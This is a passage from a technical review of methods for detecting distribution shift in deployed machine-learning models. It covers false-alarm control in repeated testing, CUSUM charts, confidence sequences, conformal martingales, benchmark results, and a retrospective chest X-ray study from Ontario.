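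The test of a harmful shift used a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and evaluated on mixtures of this group and patients over 85. The model's performance clearly worsened as the share of older patients grew. D3M detected the change about as well as the strongest alternatives, but this was an easy case because age is one of the model's inputs and the death rate was 7.8% in the older group and 0.8% in the younger. The results over time are more informative, because a detector that responds to every change would have done worse there.

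### What the guarantees assume

The paper's appendix proves, under narrow conditions, that D3M detects harmful shifts and resists flagging harmless ones. The proofs cover only two-class classification and assume no concept shift. They also apply to an idealised version of D3M that searches every model with a low error rate on the reference data. D3M itself only approximates this search by drawing models at random.

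A more serious problem is that the appendix's condition for linking disagreement to errors is impossible to meet unless two numbers, κ and ε, are both zero. Inferring that the model has become worse requires its disagreement with an alternative model to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the model's reference error rate and κ is an upper limit on how much the probability of any event can differ between the old and new inputs. But disagreement between two models is itself such an event, so its probability can rise by at most κ, as another step of the proof states.

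If the true labelling rule is among the models searched, more errors by the deployed model imply more disagreement. The model's error rate is how often it disagrees with the true rule, so when that rate rises, at least one accurate alternative disagrees with the model more than before. But an alarm from the idealised test shows only that accurate models could disagree more on the new data, which does not prove that the deployed model is the one making the errors.

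Even the idealised test can miss a harmful shift, however many inputs it receives. It compares only the largest possible disagreement on the reference data with the largest possible disagreement on the new data. If some accurate alternative model already disagrees with the deployed model on many reference inputs, the maximum may not rise on the new data, even when a different alternative disagrees more there. Nguyen and colleagues recommend training a more accurate model, which reduces the possible disagreement on the reference data.

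### Choosing between models

Models trained on opposing assumptions can also help a hospital choose which model to deploy. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante, 2026) ranks six chest X-ray models for use at a new hospital. The method sorts the new hospital's images into groups by each model's predicted probability of pneumonia. For each group, it trains one classifier as if all the images were healthy and another as if all showed pneumonia. Both classifiers also train on labelled cases of the opposite class from the old data. If one classifier does much better than the other on held-out labelled cases, the group probably consists mainly of one class, which suggests that the model separates the classes well.

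When each model had a small classifier trained on the old hospital's labels, the ranking of the six models had a correlation of 0.943 with the true ranking for all three sources of labelled data, which means that one neighbouring pair was in the wrong order each time. Ranking the models by their AUC on held-out data from the old hospital did about as well, with correlations of 1.000, 0.829 and 0.943. The new method's main advantage was with few labelled cases. With 50 held-out cases from the smallest source, its average correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.71 for the AUC. The study covers one disease and one new hospital dataset, and Larrea and colleagues selected the new images to match the old prevalence, which a hospital without labels could not do.

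## How can a monitor test repeatedly without constant false alarms?

A monitor can test repeatedly without constant false alarms if its threshold accounts for every test it will run. This makes the monitor take longer to detect a real shift. Most guarantees about false alarms also assume that cases are independent, which is often untrue of patients and customers.

### How false alarms add up

When nothing has changed, a test at α = 0.05 raises a false alarm 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent tests is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With one test a day for 30 days, it is 79%. A year of daily tests should produce about 18 false alarms.

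Tests that share a reference sample are not fully independent. If the reference patients happen to be unusually old, every window will look slightly young, and false alarms will tend to cluster. The true chance of at least one false alarm is therefore below 79%, though only slightly if the reference sample is much larger than each window.

A hospital might instead add each day's cases to one growing sample and test the total. Successive tests then share most of their data, so false alarms accumulate more slowly, but they still accumulate. A two-sided test of an average at α = 0.05, repeated after each of 20 equal batches, gives a false alarm about 25% of the time. The 5% guarantee holds only for a single test at a sample size chosen in advance. If the hospital tests every day until it gets a significant result, with no limit on the number of tests, a false alarm eventually becomes certain.

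Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, showed how repeated testing raises the error rate of a standard lower bound on an average. The bound should exceed the true average at most 10% of the time, and it met that target at any single sample size. When they recalculated it as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had been too high at some point soon exceeded 10%.

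### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction can account for repeated tests over time as well as tests of multiple features. A hospital that tests 100 features a day for 30 days runs 3,000 tests, so each p-value must be at or below 0.05/3,000, or about 0.000017. A permutation test needs at least 59,999 reshuffles to produce a p-value that small.

Suppose a shift moves one feature's average by three standard errors in every daily window. The table shows how the correction affects a one-sided test of that feature.

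| Correction | Threshold for the p-value | Chance of detection each day | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 91% | 1.1 days |
| For 30 days | 0.0017 | 53% | 1.9 days |
| For 30 days and 100 features | 0.000017 | 13% | 8 days |

A single test on all features together, such as MMD, needs a correction only for the number of days.

A monitor with no end date cannot divide α by the number of tests, but it can give each test a smaller share of α than the last. Podkopaev and Ramdas consider two schedules, in which the threshold for test number i is α/2ⁱ or 6α/(π²i²). In both, the thresholds add up to α over an unlimited number of tests. With α = 0.05, the threshold for the 30th test is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ under the first schedule and 0.00003 under the second. Even the second schedule gave looser bounds than a method designed for continuous monitoring, because the schedule ignores the overlap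 between successive results.

### Five detectors over 30 days

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five detectors on US census records with 14 features. For 30 simulated days, Singh drew each day's batch at random from the reference data, so every alarm was false. In a second experiment, Singh gradually shifted people's ages over ten days. The table gives averages over five runs. The detection rate, measured with batches of 200, is the share of days in the shifted period with an alarm.

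| Detector | False-alarm days out of 30, batch of 50 | Batch of 100 | Batch of 200 | Detection rate, 5-year shift | Detection rate, 20-year shift | Days to first alarm, 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% | 2.6 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% | 2.0 |
| Least-squares density difference | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% | 3.6 |
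| Domain classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% | 6.4 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% | No alarm |

In Singh's test, the population stability index raised an alarm every day with batches of 50, on 12.2 days with batches of 150, and never with batches of 300 or more. Singh used ten categories per feature and a fixed cut-off of 0.2. That cut-off is too low for small samples, and with 14 features, at least one is likely to exceed it by chance. Singh concludes that the index is suitable only for batches of more than about 200 cases, but that limit would change with the number of categories and features.

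MMD missed even the 20-year shift. Singh attributes this to the default kernel. Another possible cause is the census weight, a feature whose values reach the hundreds of thousands. The paper describes no rescaling, so this feature may have dominated the distances between people.

Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms while somewhat reducing sensitivity. The paper's tables do not support this, because the false-alarm counts are identical with and without the correction and there are no detection rates for the corrected tests. The uncorrected counts are also surprisingly low. One test a day at α = 0.05 should give 1.5 false-alarm days out of 30, and 14 independent tests a day should give about 15, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test never averaged more than 0.4. The software may have applied a correction in both versions of that test, but this would not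 explain the equally low counts for MMD, which needs only one test a day.

### Control charts and the cost of waiting

Control charts, a standard tool for monitoring factory production, will eventually raise a false alarm, but the user chooses the average run length, the expected number of tests until the first one. For independent tests at significance level α, the average run length is 1/α, so daily tests have an average run length of 20 days at α = 0.05 and 1,000 days at α = 0.001.

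The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart carries evidence over from one day to the next. Let z_t be the deviation on day t, in standard errors. The chart tracks

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + z_t − k)

and raises an alarm when C_t reaches a limit h. The allowance k keeps ordinary variation from building up. With k = 0.5, deviations of 1.2, −0.3 and 1.8 give sums of 0.7, 0 and 1.3.

If the deviations are independent and normally distributed, k = 0.5 and h = 5 give one false alarm about every 940 days on average. A shift that adds one standard error every day then triggers an alarm after about 10 days on average. A chart that judges each day separately and has the same false alarm rate takes about 52 days. These figures depend on knowing the distribution of z_t. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) notes that CUSUM and the related Shiryaev-Roberts chart make very strong assumptions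 about the data before and after the change.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, point out that a monitor with a long average run length (the average time until a false alarm) can still raise false alarms early. For example, if a monitor raises a false alarm on the first day half the time and after 2,000 days otherwise, its average run length is about 1,000 days. Their method also limits the chance of a false alarm within the first m cases to m divided by the chosen run length. Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, use simulation to set a threshold that varies over time, which keeps the false-alarm rate the same at every step. Their method works with MMD and needs no labels.

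Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also show how much delay a longer run length costs. For a late change and a long run length, the shortest achievable delay is approximately

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / KL

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average evidence that each new case provides for the new distribution over the old one. If a shift moves a normally distributed feature by one standard deviation, KL is 0.5. The delay is then about 14 cases for a run length of 1,000 and 28 for a run length of a million. Twice the delay therefore makes false alarms a thousand times rarer. But for a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, KL is 0.005 and the same delays become 1,400 and 2,800 cases.

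Window size involves a similar trade-off. According to *The Window Dilemma* (2026), small windows react quickly, while large ones are more stable and better suited to slow changes.

### Confidence sequences and the error rate

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The intervals are wider, but the user can check the results at any time and stop for any reason without losing the 95% guarantee.

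Podkopaev and Ramdas use a confidence sequence to test for a harmful shift when labels are available, perhaps after a delay:

1. Calculate an upper bound U on the model's error rate from labelled reference data.
2. Choose a tolerance τ for a rise in the error rate.
3. As new labels arrive, update a lower bound L_t on the average error rate since monitoring began.
4. Raise an alarm when L_t > U + τ.

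If U and L_t each have a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising an alarm without a harmful shift is at most 5%. This guarantee holds for any kind of shift, including concept shift, even if the distribution keeps changing.

Suppose the error rate is 10% on 1,000 reference cases, U is 12.5% and τ is five percentage points, so the monitor raises an alarm when L_t exceeds 17.5%. If the model now gets 25% of cases wrong, L_t might be 11% after 100 cases and 18% after 350. If the true error rate instead rises from 10% to 16%, the shift is harmful because the increase exceeds τ, but the monitor will probably never detect it, since L_t approaches only 16%. A larger reference sample would lower the limit by bringing U closer to 10%.

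The average error rate since monitoring began also responds slowly to a late change. If the error rate is 10% for 1,000 cases and then jumps to 30%, the average takes another 600 cases to reach 17.5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm when any of them does. This guarantees only that the average run length, the expected number of cases before a false alarm, is at least 1/δ, where δ is the error allowance of each test. With δ = 0.05 that is only 20 cases, so the user must choose a much smaller δ.

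One experiment tested three kinds of damage to images of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten points. Only moving the digits within the frame consistently harmed the model, although to a human eye this was arguably the mildest change. The delay before an alarm also depends on how much harm a shift does. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a related method whose expected delay is shorter when the average loss rises more.

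The need for labels limits the method, especially if the first labels to arrive come from the easiest cases. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace the true errors with those predicted by a second model in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) object in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* that guarantees without labels rest on assumptions that are difficult to check, and they combine a few true labels with many produced by a model. Suppose the model-made labels imply an error rate of 12% on 10,000 unlabelled cases. On 100 labelled cases, they imply 11% but the true rate is 15%. Adding the four-point difference to 12% gives an estimate of 16%. This estimate is correct on average however poor the model-made labels are, so the guarantee on false alarms still holds.

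### Tests as bets

A test can also be a series of bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes a test martingale as the wealth of a player who starts with 1 and bets at odds that are fair under this null hypothesis. If nothing has changed, the player's expected wealth stays at 1, so large winnings are evidence of a shift.

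By Ville's inequality, the chance that the player's wealth ever reaches c is at most 1/c under the null hypothesis. If it reached 20 more than 5% of the time, a player who stopped there would expect to finish with more than the starting wealth of 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is impossible at fair odds. If the monitor raises an alarm only when wealth reaches 20, its chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, no matter how often the user checks.

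Suppose half of the reference patients have a predicted risk above some value. For each new patient, a player bets 20% of their current wealth that the risk will be above that value, so their wealth is multiplied by 1.2 after a win and 0.8 after a loss. If a shift puts 70% of patients above the value, the wealth typically grows by about 6% per patient and reaches 20 times its starting value after about 50 patients.

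If nothing has changed, the player slowly loses. After 500 patients, the wealth has typically fallen to about 0.00004. A shift that begins at that point takes about 220 patients to detect instead of 50, because the player must first recover the losses.

A CUSUM version avoids this problem by comparing the current wealth with its lowest earlier value and raising an alarm when the ratio reaches c. This version doesn't limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but it guarantees an average run length of at least c before one. With c = 10,000, detecting the same shift takes about 150 patients, however long the quiet period was.

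### Conformal test martingales

The player in this example needs to know what share of reference patients lies above the chosen value. A conformal test martingale instead learns what is normal from the cases themselves. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, describe the procedure:

1. Give each case a score for how unusual it is, such as its distance from the nearest training case.
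2. Calculate a p-value for the newest case, the share of cases so far that are at least as unusual, with ties broken at random.
3. Bet on whether the p-value will be small or large, and multiply the wealth by the result.

The guarantee requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning every order of the cases is equally likely. The newest case is then equally likely to take any rank, so the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A bet on small values can multiply the wealth by 1.5 − p, which averages 1 over that range. A p-value of 0.02 raises the wealth by 48%, and one of 0.90 reduces it by 40%.

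Vovk and colleagues tested several scores on data that changed from white wine to red. The distance to the nearest training wine, which needs no labels, triggered an alarm after a median of 29 red wines, with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Scores based on errors in predicting the wines' quality took between 55 and 720 red wines. Distance was fastest because red and white wines differ chemically, but it would respond just as quickly to a change that did not affect the predictions.

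The method can also miss a shift because new cases join those used for comparison, so shifted cases gradually stop looking unusual. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, conformal martingales reliably detected only sharp changes, and behaved similarly under slow harmless and slow harmful drift. If the shift was present from the first case, the wealth did not grow because there were no unshifted cases to compare with.

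Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that a standard conformal martingale's detection delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change. Their alternative starts a new series of bets at every case and combines the results. In one simulation, it detected the change about 350 times as fast when the change came at the latest point they tried. With scores learned from the data, it achieves the shortest possible delay in large samples.

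### WATCH

A standard conformal martingale responds to any change, including harmless ones. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adds weights so that the monitor can adapt to a mild covariate shift. It runs one martingale on the inputs alone and another on the model's prediction errors, so the second needs labels.

When the first martingale detects a change in the inputs, WATCH uses a domain classifier to estimate importance weights for the earlier cases. Suppose 80% of past patients were young, with small prediction errors, and 20% were old, with larger ones. If half of the new patients are old, half of the unweighted p-values will fall below 0.20 and the monitor will soon raise an alarm. After weighting, old patients make up half of the comparison group too, so their p-values spread evenly from 0 to 0.50 and the wealth stops growing.

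An alarm from the second martingale means the weights do not account for the errors. If the first martingale has also detected a change, WATCH diagnoses a covariate shift too extreme to adapt to; otherwise, it diagnoses concept shift.

Prinster and colleagues created a harmless covariate shift after 500 cases in data from a US survey of medical spending. The standard martingale raised an unnecessary alarm, while WATCH adapted to the shift. On three datasets with concept shift, WATCH took 116 to 190 cases on average to raise an alarm, compared with 537 to 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, when both were set to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. When both were instead set to an average run length of 20,000, WATCH was clearly faster on only one of the three datasets.

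The guarantee assumes the weights are correct, so poorly estimated weights can cause an alarm by themselves. Prinster and colleagues also had to correct their theorem by adding the condition that each new case may depend on which cases came before it, but not on their order.

A shift that WATCH can adapt to may still be harmful. In the earlier example, the growth of group B raises the model's error rate by ten percentage points, even though accuracy within each group stays the same. If its weights were correct, WATCH would probably not raise an alarm. It would widen its prediction intervals so that they still contained the true outcome at the chosen rate, but wider intervals do not help a hospital that uses only the model's single best prediction.

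### Seasons, weekly cycles and repeated patients

All these guarantees become unreliable when cases depend on one another or follow a cycle. Singh's random batches had neither problem, so real data may produce many more alarms.

Several images from the same patient provide less information than the same number of independent images. Suppose each patient contributes four images, and the measurements from one patient have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average is then 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times as large as for independent images, so 200 images give an average only as precise as 80 independent ones would. A two-sided test that ignores this has a false-alarm rate of about 22% instead of 5%. Successive windows are also correlated if patients return in later weeks or the windows overlap. A 30-day window tested every day shares 29 days with the one before, so one day of data that is unusual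 by chance can cause false alarms for a month.

Weekly and seasonal cycles cause alarms that correctly detect a difference in distribution but provide no new information. If a hospital sees mostly emergencies at weekends, every Saturday differs from a reference sample that covers the whole week. A conformal martingale has the same weakness, because a long winter produces many similar cases in a row, and betting on that pattern increases the martingale's value.

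The simplest remedy is to match the reference sample to the context, for example by comparing Saturdays with earlier Saturdays and January with the previous January. This leaves fewer reference cases, and a hospital with one year of data has only one January, which may have been unusual. Another option is to weight a larger reference sample so that its mix of weekdays or hospital sites matches that of the new window. Either way, the test can no longer detect a change in the variable used for matching.

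A hospital can also set its threshold from past weeks instead of random samples of cases. It calculates the test statistic for each past week and raises an alarm only if the new week's statistic is more extreme than all of theirs. This preserves the links between cases within a week. However, it needs at least 19 past weeks for a false-alarm rate of 5%, and those weeks must be comparable with the new one.

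A monitor that compares new data only with recent data can miss gradual change. If a hospital always compares this month with the last, and the average age of its patients rises by 0.3 years a month, no single comparison may look unusual, but after three years the patients are almost 11 years older. A fixed reference sample would reveal the trend, but it can become outdated. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, which covers 11 years of loans, ordinary change eventually pushed the combined alarm score to its maximum, so the score could not rise when a new problem appeared. A hospital can use both a recent and a fixed reference sample if it accounts for both sets of tests when setting its thresholds.

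## How well do the detectors work on benchmarks?

On benchmarks, the best detectors flag most large shifts from a few dozen unlabelled inputs but miss many small ones even with thousands. The best detector depends on the kind of shift and how much new data the detector can learn from. Many benchmarks include few unshifted samples, so a detector can score well by raising alarms often.

### Large shifts and small ones

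Many later studies build on the benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues published in 2019. They trained networks on MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's small photographs, then altered held-out images in ten ways. They added three levels of noise, rotated, moved and enlarged the images by three different amounts, and removed images of one class. They also made adversarial changes, tiny alterations designed to make the model err, and combined some of the other changes. They applied each change to 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. Each rate in the table comes from 300 tests at α = 0.05, which cover these 30 conditions on both collections with five random splits of the data.

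| Detector | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities, one class at a time | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, one at a time | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| MMD on raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | Not run |
| MMD on codes from an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |

Detection rates varied widely around these averages. With 20 images, the test on the model's probabilities detected 54% of large shifts, 21% of medium ones and no small ones. It needed 10,000 images to detect 54% of the small shifts. With 1,000 images, the test detected 84% of shifts that affected every image but only 54% of those that affected one in ten.

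Some of the missed shifts would hardly matter in practice. The weakest noise had a standard deviation of 1 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, and the test detected it only 10% of the time with 10,000 images. Noise that faint is invisible to people and unlikely to affect a model.

Some of the detected shifts were harmless. Rabanser and colleagues used COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects on a turntable, with views from one side as the reference sample and views from the other side as the new data. The tests detected the rotation, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. When the researchers mixed the angles at random, the tests correctly detected no shift. The tests also detected a difference between MNIST's official training and test sets, caused by the slant in the sixes described earlier, and the researchers judged it harmless.

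### Hidden changes in a patient population

A change in the mix of patients can be harder to detect than damage to the images, because every new image may still look ordinary. Koch and colleagues simulated such changes with 130,486 retinal photographs from 31,805 patients. They compared a domain classifier, a learned deep kernel, and Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the output probabilities of a model that grades diabetic eye disease. In each simulation, the new images came from only one part of the reference population, such as women, patients from one ethnic group, patients with another eye disease, or patients whose images were of only adequate quality.

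The domain classifier did best overall. With 500 test images, it needed 500 training images to detect the shifts in quality and illness every time. The shift to women was much harder to detect. Experts cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, so any trace of it must be subtle. The classifier detected this shift 79% of the time after training on 30,000 images, which a clinic taking 100 photographs a day would need 300 days to collect. The other two tests failed to detect it.

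Shifts to a small ethnic group were easier to detect than a shift to the largest one. White, African and Asian patients each made up at most about a tenth of the reference data, and the classifier needed only 100 to 500 training images to detect a shift to any of these groups every time. Latin American patients made up about 70%, so a shift to them alone changed the data less. The classifier needed 2,000 training images to detect this shift almost every time, and the other tests could not detect it. All three tests had false-alarm rates near the nominal 5%, so the classifier's higher detection rate was not due to raising more alarms in general.

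The two shifts that were hardest to detect, to women and to Latin American patients, would also have done little harm. The grading model found 66% of patients who needed a referral overall, and the same share among women and among Latin American patients. It found only 54% among White patients, and a shift to them was among the easiest to detect. This is partly because a group that makes up most of the reference data largely determines the average performance.

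### Why the rankings differ

Rabanser and colleagues found that the best detector was a test on the model's probabilities, while Koch and colleagues found that it was a domain classifier. One reason for the difference is the amount of data used to train the classifier. Rabanser and colleagues trained theirs on half of each window, so a window of 100 images gave it only 50 new images to learn from. Koch and colleagues used a separate training set, usually of 500 images or more. In Rabanser and colleagues' study, the classifier's disadvantage shrank from 26 percentage points with 100 images to 12 with 10,000. A test on the model's outputs needs no new training images, which is partly why Roschewitz and colleagues chose tests on outputs and embeddings.

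The ranking also depends on how subtle the shift is. When Koch and colleagues used new photographs too poor to interpret, all three tests detected the shift every time with only 100 training images. The tests differed much more when the new photographs were of merely adequate quality.

A test on the model's outputs can detect only changes that affect those outputs. Sex should have little effect on the grading model's predictions, so a shift to women barely changes its probabilities. Adversarial changes, by contrast, barely alter the pixels but are designed to alter the prediction. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) reran three of the original tests in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, and their detection rates differed from the published ones by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, tests on single pixels and on random combinations of pixels detected none of the adversarial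 shifts, and MMD detected 7%. In the original study, the test on the model's probabilities detected 83% of adversarial shifts across MNIST and CIFAR-10 together, so it must have detected at least two-thirds of the CIFAR-10 shifts.

The same pattern appears in tabular data. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt simulated ten types of shift in 21 datasets, using random forests as the models. They also combined detectors, testing both the features and the model's probabilities and raising an alarm if either test found a change. The table gives the average percentage of shifts detected with 1,000 cases.

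| Simulated change | Model's probabilities | Individual features | Domain classifier | Features and probabilities combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove part of the largest class | 23 | 11 | 0 | 34 |
| Keep only the smallest class | 60 | 55 | 46 | 73 |
| Add slight noise | 74 | 96 | 100 | 99 |
| Make adversarial changes at the decision boundary | 72 | 77 | 70 | 98 |
| Drop many cases with low feature values | 42 | 71 | 70 | 72 |
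| Keep only cases that resemble the smallest class | 44 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Among the single detectors, the test on probabilities was best when the class frequencies changed, while tests on the features were better when a selection process changed which cases entered the data. The combined detector did well on both, which is useful when nobody knows what kind of shift to expect. However, part of its lead may come from its threshold, which Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt adjusted for each dataset using 100 comparisons of unshifted samples. The single detectors in the table used the standard threshold. In a separate comparison, the adjusted threshold made the single detectors more sensitive too.

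A test on a model's outputs also needs the model to be reasonably accurate. When Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt replaced some of the models' predictions with random ones, average accuracy fell from 87% to 52%, and the detection rate for slight noise fell from 82% to 42%. At an accuracy of 40%, the test detected nothing.

### How small can the window be?

In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) tested a detector on windows of 10 to 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The detector sets ten thresholds for the model's confidence so that a known share of reference images exceeds each one. It then averages how far a new window falls short of those shares. If 50% of reference images exceed a threshold but only 30% of the window's images do, the shortfall is 20 percentage points.

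They measured how well each detector separated shifted windows from unshifted ones, using three types of network. With 50 images, their method had an AUC of 0.94 or 0.95, compared with 0.82 to 0.89 for Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the model's probabilities. With 1,000 images, both reached at least 0.98. The method stores only the ten thresholds and their expected shares, so with a million reference images it checked a window in less than a millisecond, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests took 95 seconds.

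The new method did much worse on ImageNet-O, which contains images of objects outside the model's 1,000 classes, chosen because a classifier was confident about them. With ten of these images, its AUC was 0.61, while MMD on the model's embeddings reached 0.96. MMD did worse than the new method on average, perhaps partly because it had only 1,000 reference images, while the other methods had 49,000.

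The AUC does not depend on a detector's alarm threshold, and this method's threshold is questionable. An unshifted window will often fall slightly short of some expected shares by chance. Because the method counts these shortfalls and ignores excesses, its p-values are probably too small, so a user could get more false alarms than the chosen α implies.

### Benchmarks from 2026

Newer benchmarks include more natural shifts and much larger datasets, but no detector is clearly best on them. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), Almansour and Tonguz trained networks on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on two others, which lowered accuracy by 5 to 14 percentage points. They applied detectors from two open-source packages to the networks' embeddings. In the main comparison, a Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the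 squared gaps between cumulative shares instead of taking the largest gap, had a high detection rate with a window of 16 images. Another detector, based on Hellinger distance, had a low rate with 16 images but improved with larger windows. The results varied with the network and the test collection.

Scores for individual images were less useful for the same pair of collections. Their AUCs for separating old photographs from new ones ranged from 0.71 to 0.77. A threshold that caught 95% of one group would have wrongly flagged at least 83% of the other.

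Pullu and colleagues ran five tests on 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol, after adding an artificial outcome whose relation to the features changed partway through. Three of the tests raised an alarm in at least 98% of windows, whether or not the researchers had introduced a change there. They attribute the alarms from the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on individual columns to columns that act like identification numbers, whose values differed between the reference rows and later rows. Those differences are real but unrelated to the change they wanted to detect.

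A faster approximation of MMD did best. When the artificial change was strong, it raised an alarm in 80% of affected windows and 3% of unaffected ones. Across strong and weak changes together, it detected only 40%, which implies that it missed almost all of the weak ones, which altered fewer than 0.6% of outcomes. The 3% figure may also be too low, because Pullu and colleagues set the threshold using some of the same unaffected windows. More importantly, the features did not change, so the tests could detect the change only because their input also included the artificial outcome.

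Like *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses unshifted data in its evaluation. It tests models that screen text for harmful content, and pairs each shifted stream of text with an unshifted one. All 800 shifted streams eventually triggered an alarm, but the study counts a success only if the alarm came after the shift and the paired stream triggered none. This happened in 694 cases, or 87%. The false-alarm rate ranged from 2% to 10% across the models. One possible reason is that each threshold was based on only 50 unshifted streams and depended on the two or three most extreme.

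### Weaknesses in the benchmark designs

A useless detector can score very well on a benchmark with too few unshifted trials. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt's overall accuracy score includes ten types of shift for every unshifted case. A detector that always raised an alarm would therefore score 91%, higher than the 83% the best real detector scored with 2,000 cases.

Rabanser and colleagues also averaged the p-values from five runs before comparing them with the threshold α, so α no longer equals the false-alarm rate. If the runs were independent and nothing had changed, the average would fall below 0.05 only about once in 120,000 times, instead of once in 20. Averaging also makes shifts harder to detect, because a single p-value of 0.25 rules out an alarm however small the other four are. The paper included unshifted data but gave no overall false-alarm rate. Five splits are too few to estimate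 one for a single dataset and sample size, since even five tests with no alarms are compatible with a true rate as high as 45%.

Most of these benchmarks also make detection easier by giving the detector one sample from before the shift and one from after. In deployment, no one knows in advance when a shift will begin, and the first windows of data it affects may contain mostly ordinary cases. Real changes can also build up over weeks, as they did in the Ontario chest X-rays when COVID-19 arrived. The low detection rates when only 10% of images were altered give some idea of how much harder such shifts are to detect.

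Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, address some of these problems by adding abrupt and gradual changes to real data at random points. They count an alarm as correct only if it comes within a set time of the change, and they report false alarms relative to the number of cases. They also choose each detector's settings on other datasets, so the settings aren't tuned to the test data. Most of their 14 detectors track the model's errors and therefore need labels, so the ranking gives little information about monitoring without labels. The same scoring rules would work for unlabelled data, though.

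Cerqueira and colleagues first shuffle the data to remove any unknown shifts, but this also removes seasonal patterns and other links between neighbouring cases. Random splits do the same, so benchmarks built either way leave out the extra alarms that weekly cycles and returning patients cause. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) keeps difficult real streams, including some with long stable periods or changes that barely affect performance. But its detectors monitor the model's performance, so they also need labels.

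Most benchmarks count every detected shift as a success, even if the shift doesn't lower the model's performance. A detector therefore scores a success for detecting rotated objects in COIL-100 or a shift to women in the retinal photographs. The three main shifts on which Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with other detectors all lower performance, so that comparison doesn't test whether a detector ignores harmless shifts. Bar-Shalom and colleagues report how much accuracy each network lost under most of their shifts, but their average score gives no more weight to noise that lowered one network's accuracy by 75 percentage points than to noise that lowered another's by 1.4.

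## How well do the detectors work on data from real deployments?

Detectors run on data from real deployments can detect major disruptions such as the arrival of COVID-19, though sometimes weeks late. It is much less clear whether their alarms mean that predictions have become worse. Most of the evidence is retrospective, meaning that researchers ran the detectors on old records as if the data were arriving live. Reports on detectors in live use are rarer, and most of the problems they describe were found by other means than the detectors.

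### COVID-19 in Ontario

Kore and colleagues retrospectively studied chest X-rays taken from 78,542 patients at a three-site hospital system in Ontario between January 2016 and December 2020. To replay the pandemic, they drew 500 images from one 30-day period and 500 from a later one, with a 30-day gap between them. They extended the periods when too few patients came in. An autoencoder reduced each image to 512 numbers. The researchers combined these with the model's 14 predictions, then compared the two samples using MMD.

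The test detected the first wave and then its end, with a delay. The end counted as a change because the reference sample moved forward in time with the window. Radiologists would not have needed either alarm, since the new pattern in the lungs and the drop in other kinds of patients were obvious to them. The p-values were not corrected for repeated testing, which makes false alarms more likely.

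The same method was worse at detecting shifts smaller than the pandemic. In a second experiment, Kore and colleagues replaced part of the new sample with patients from a single group. For an "increase of 40%" in men, they drew 40% of the new sample from men only and left the rest with the usual mix. If half of all patients are men, this raises their share to 70%. With 4,000 images in each sample, the result was significant only when the increase reached about 40%. With 500, the p-value did not fall below 0.1 at any increase they tried. A small provider would need months to collect 4,000 X-rays, though a large one might do it in days.

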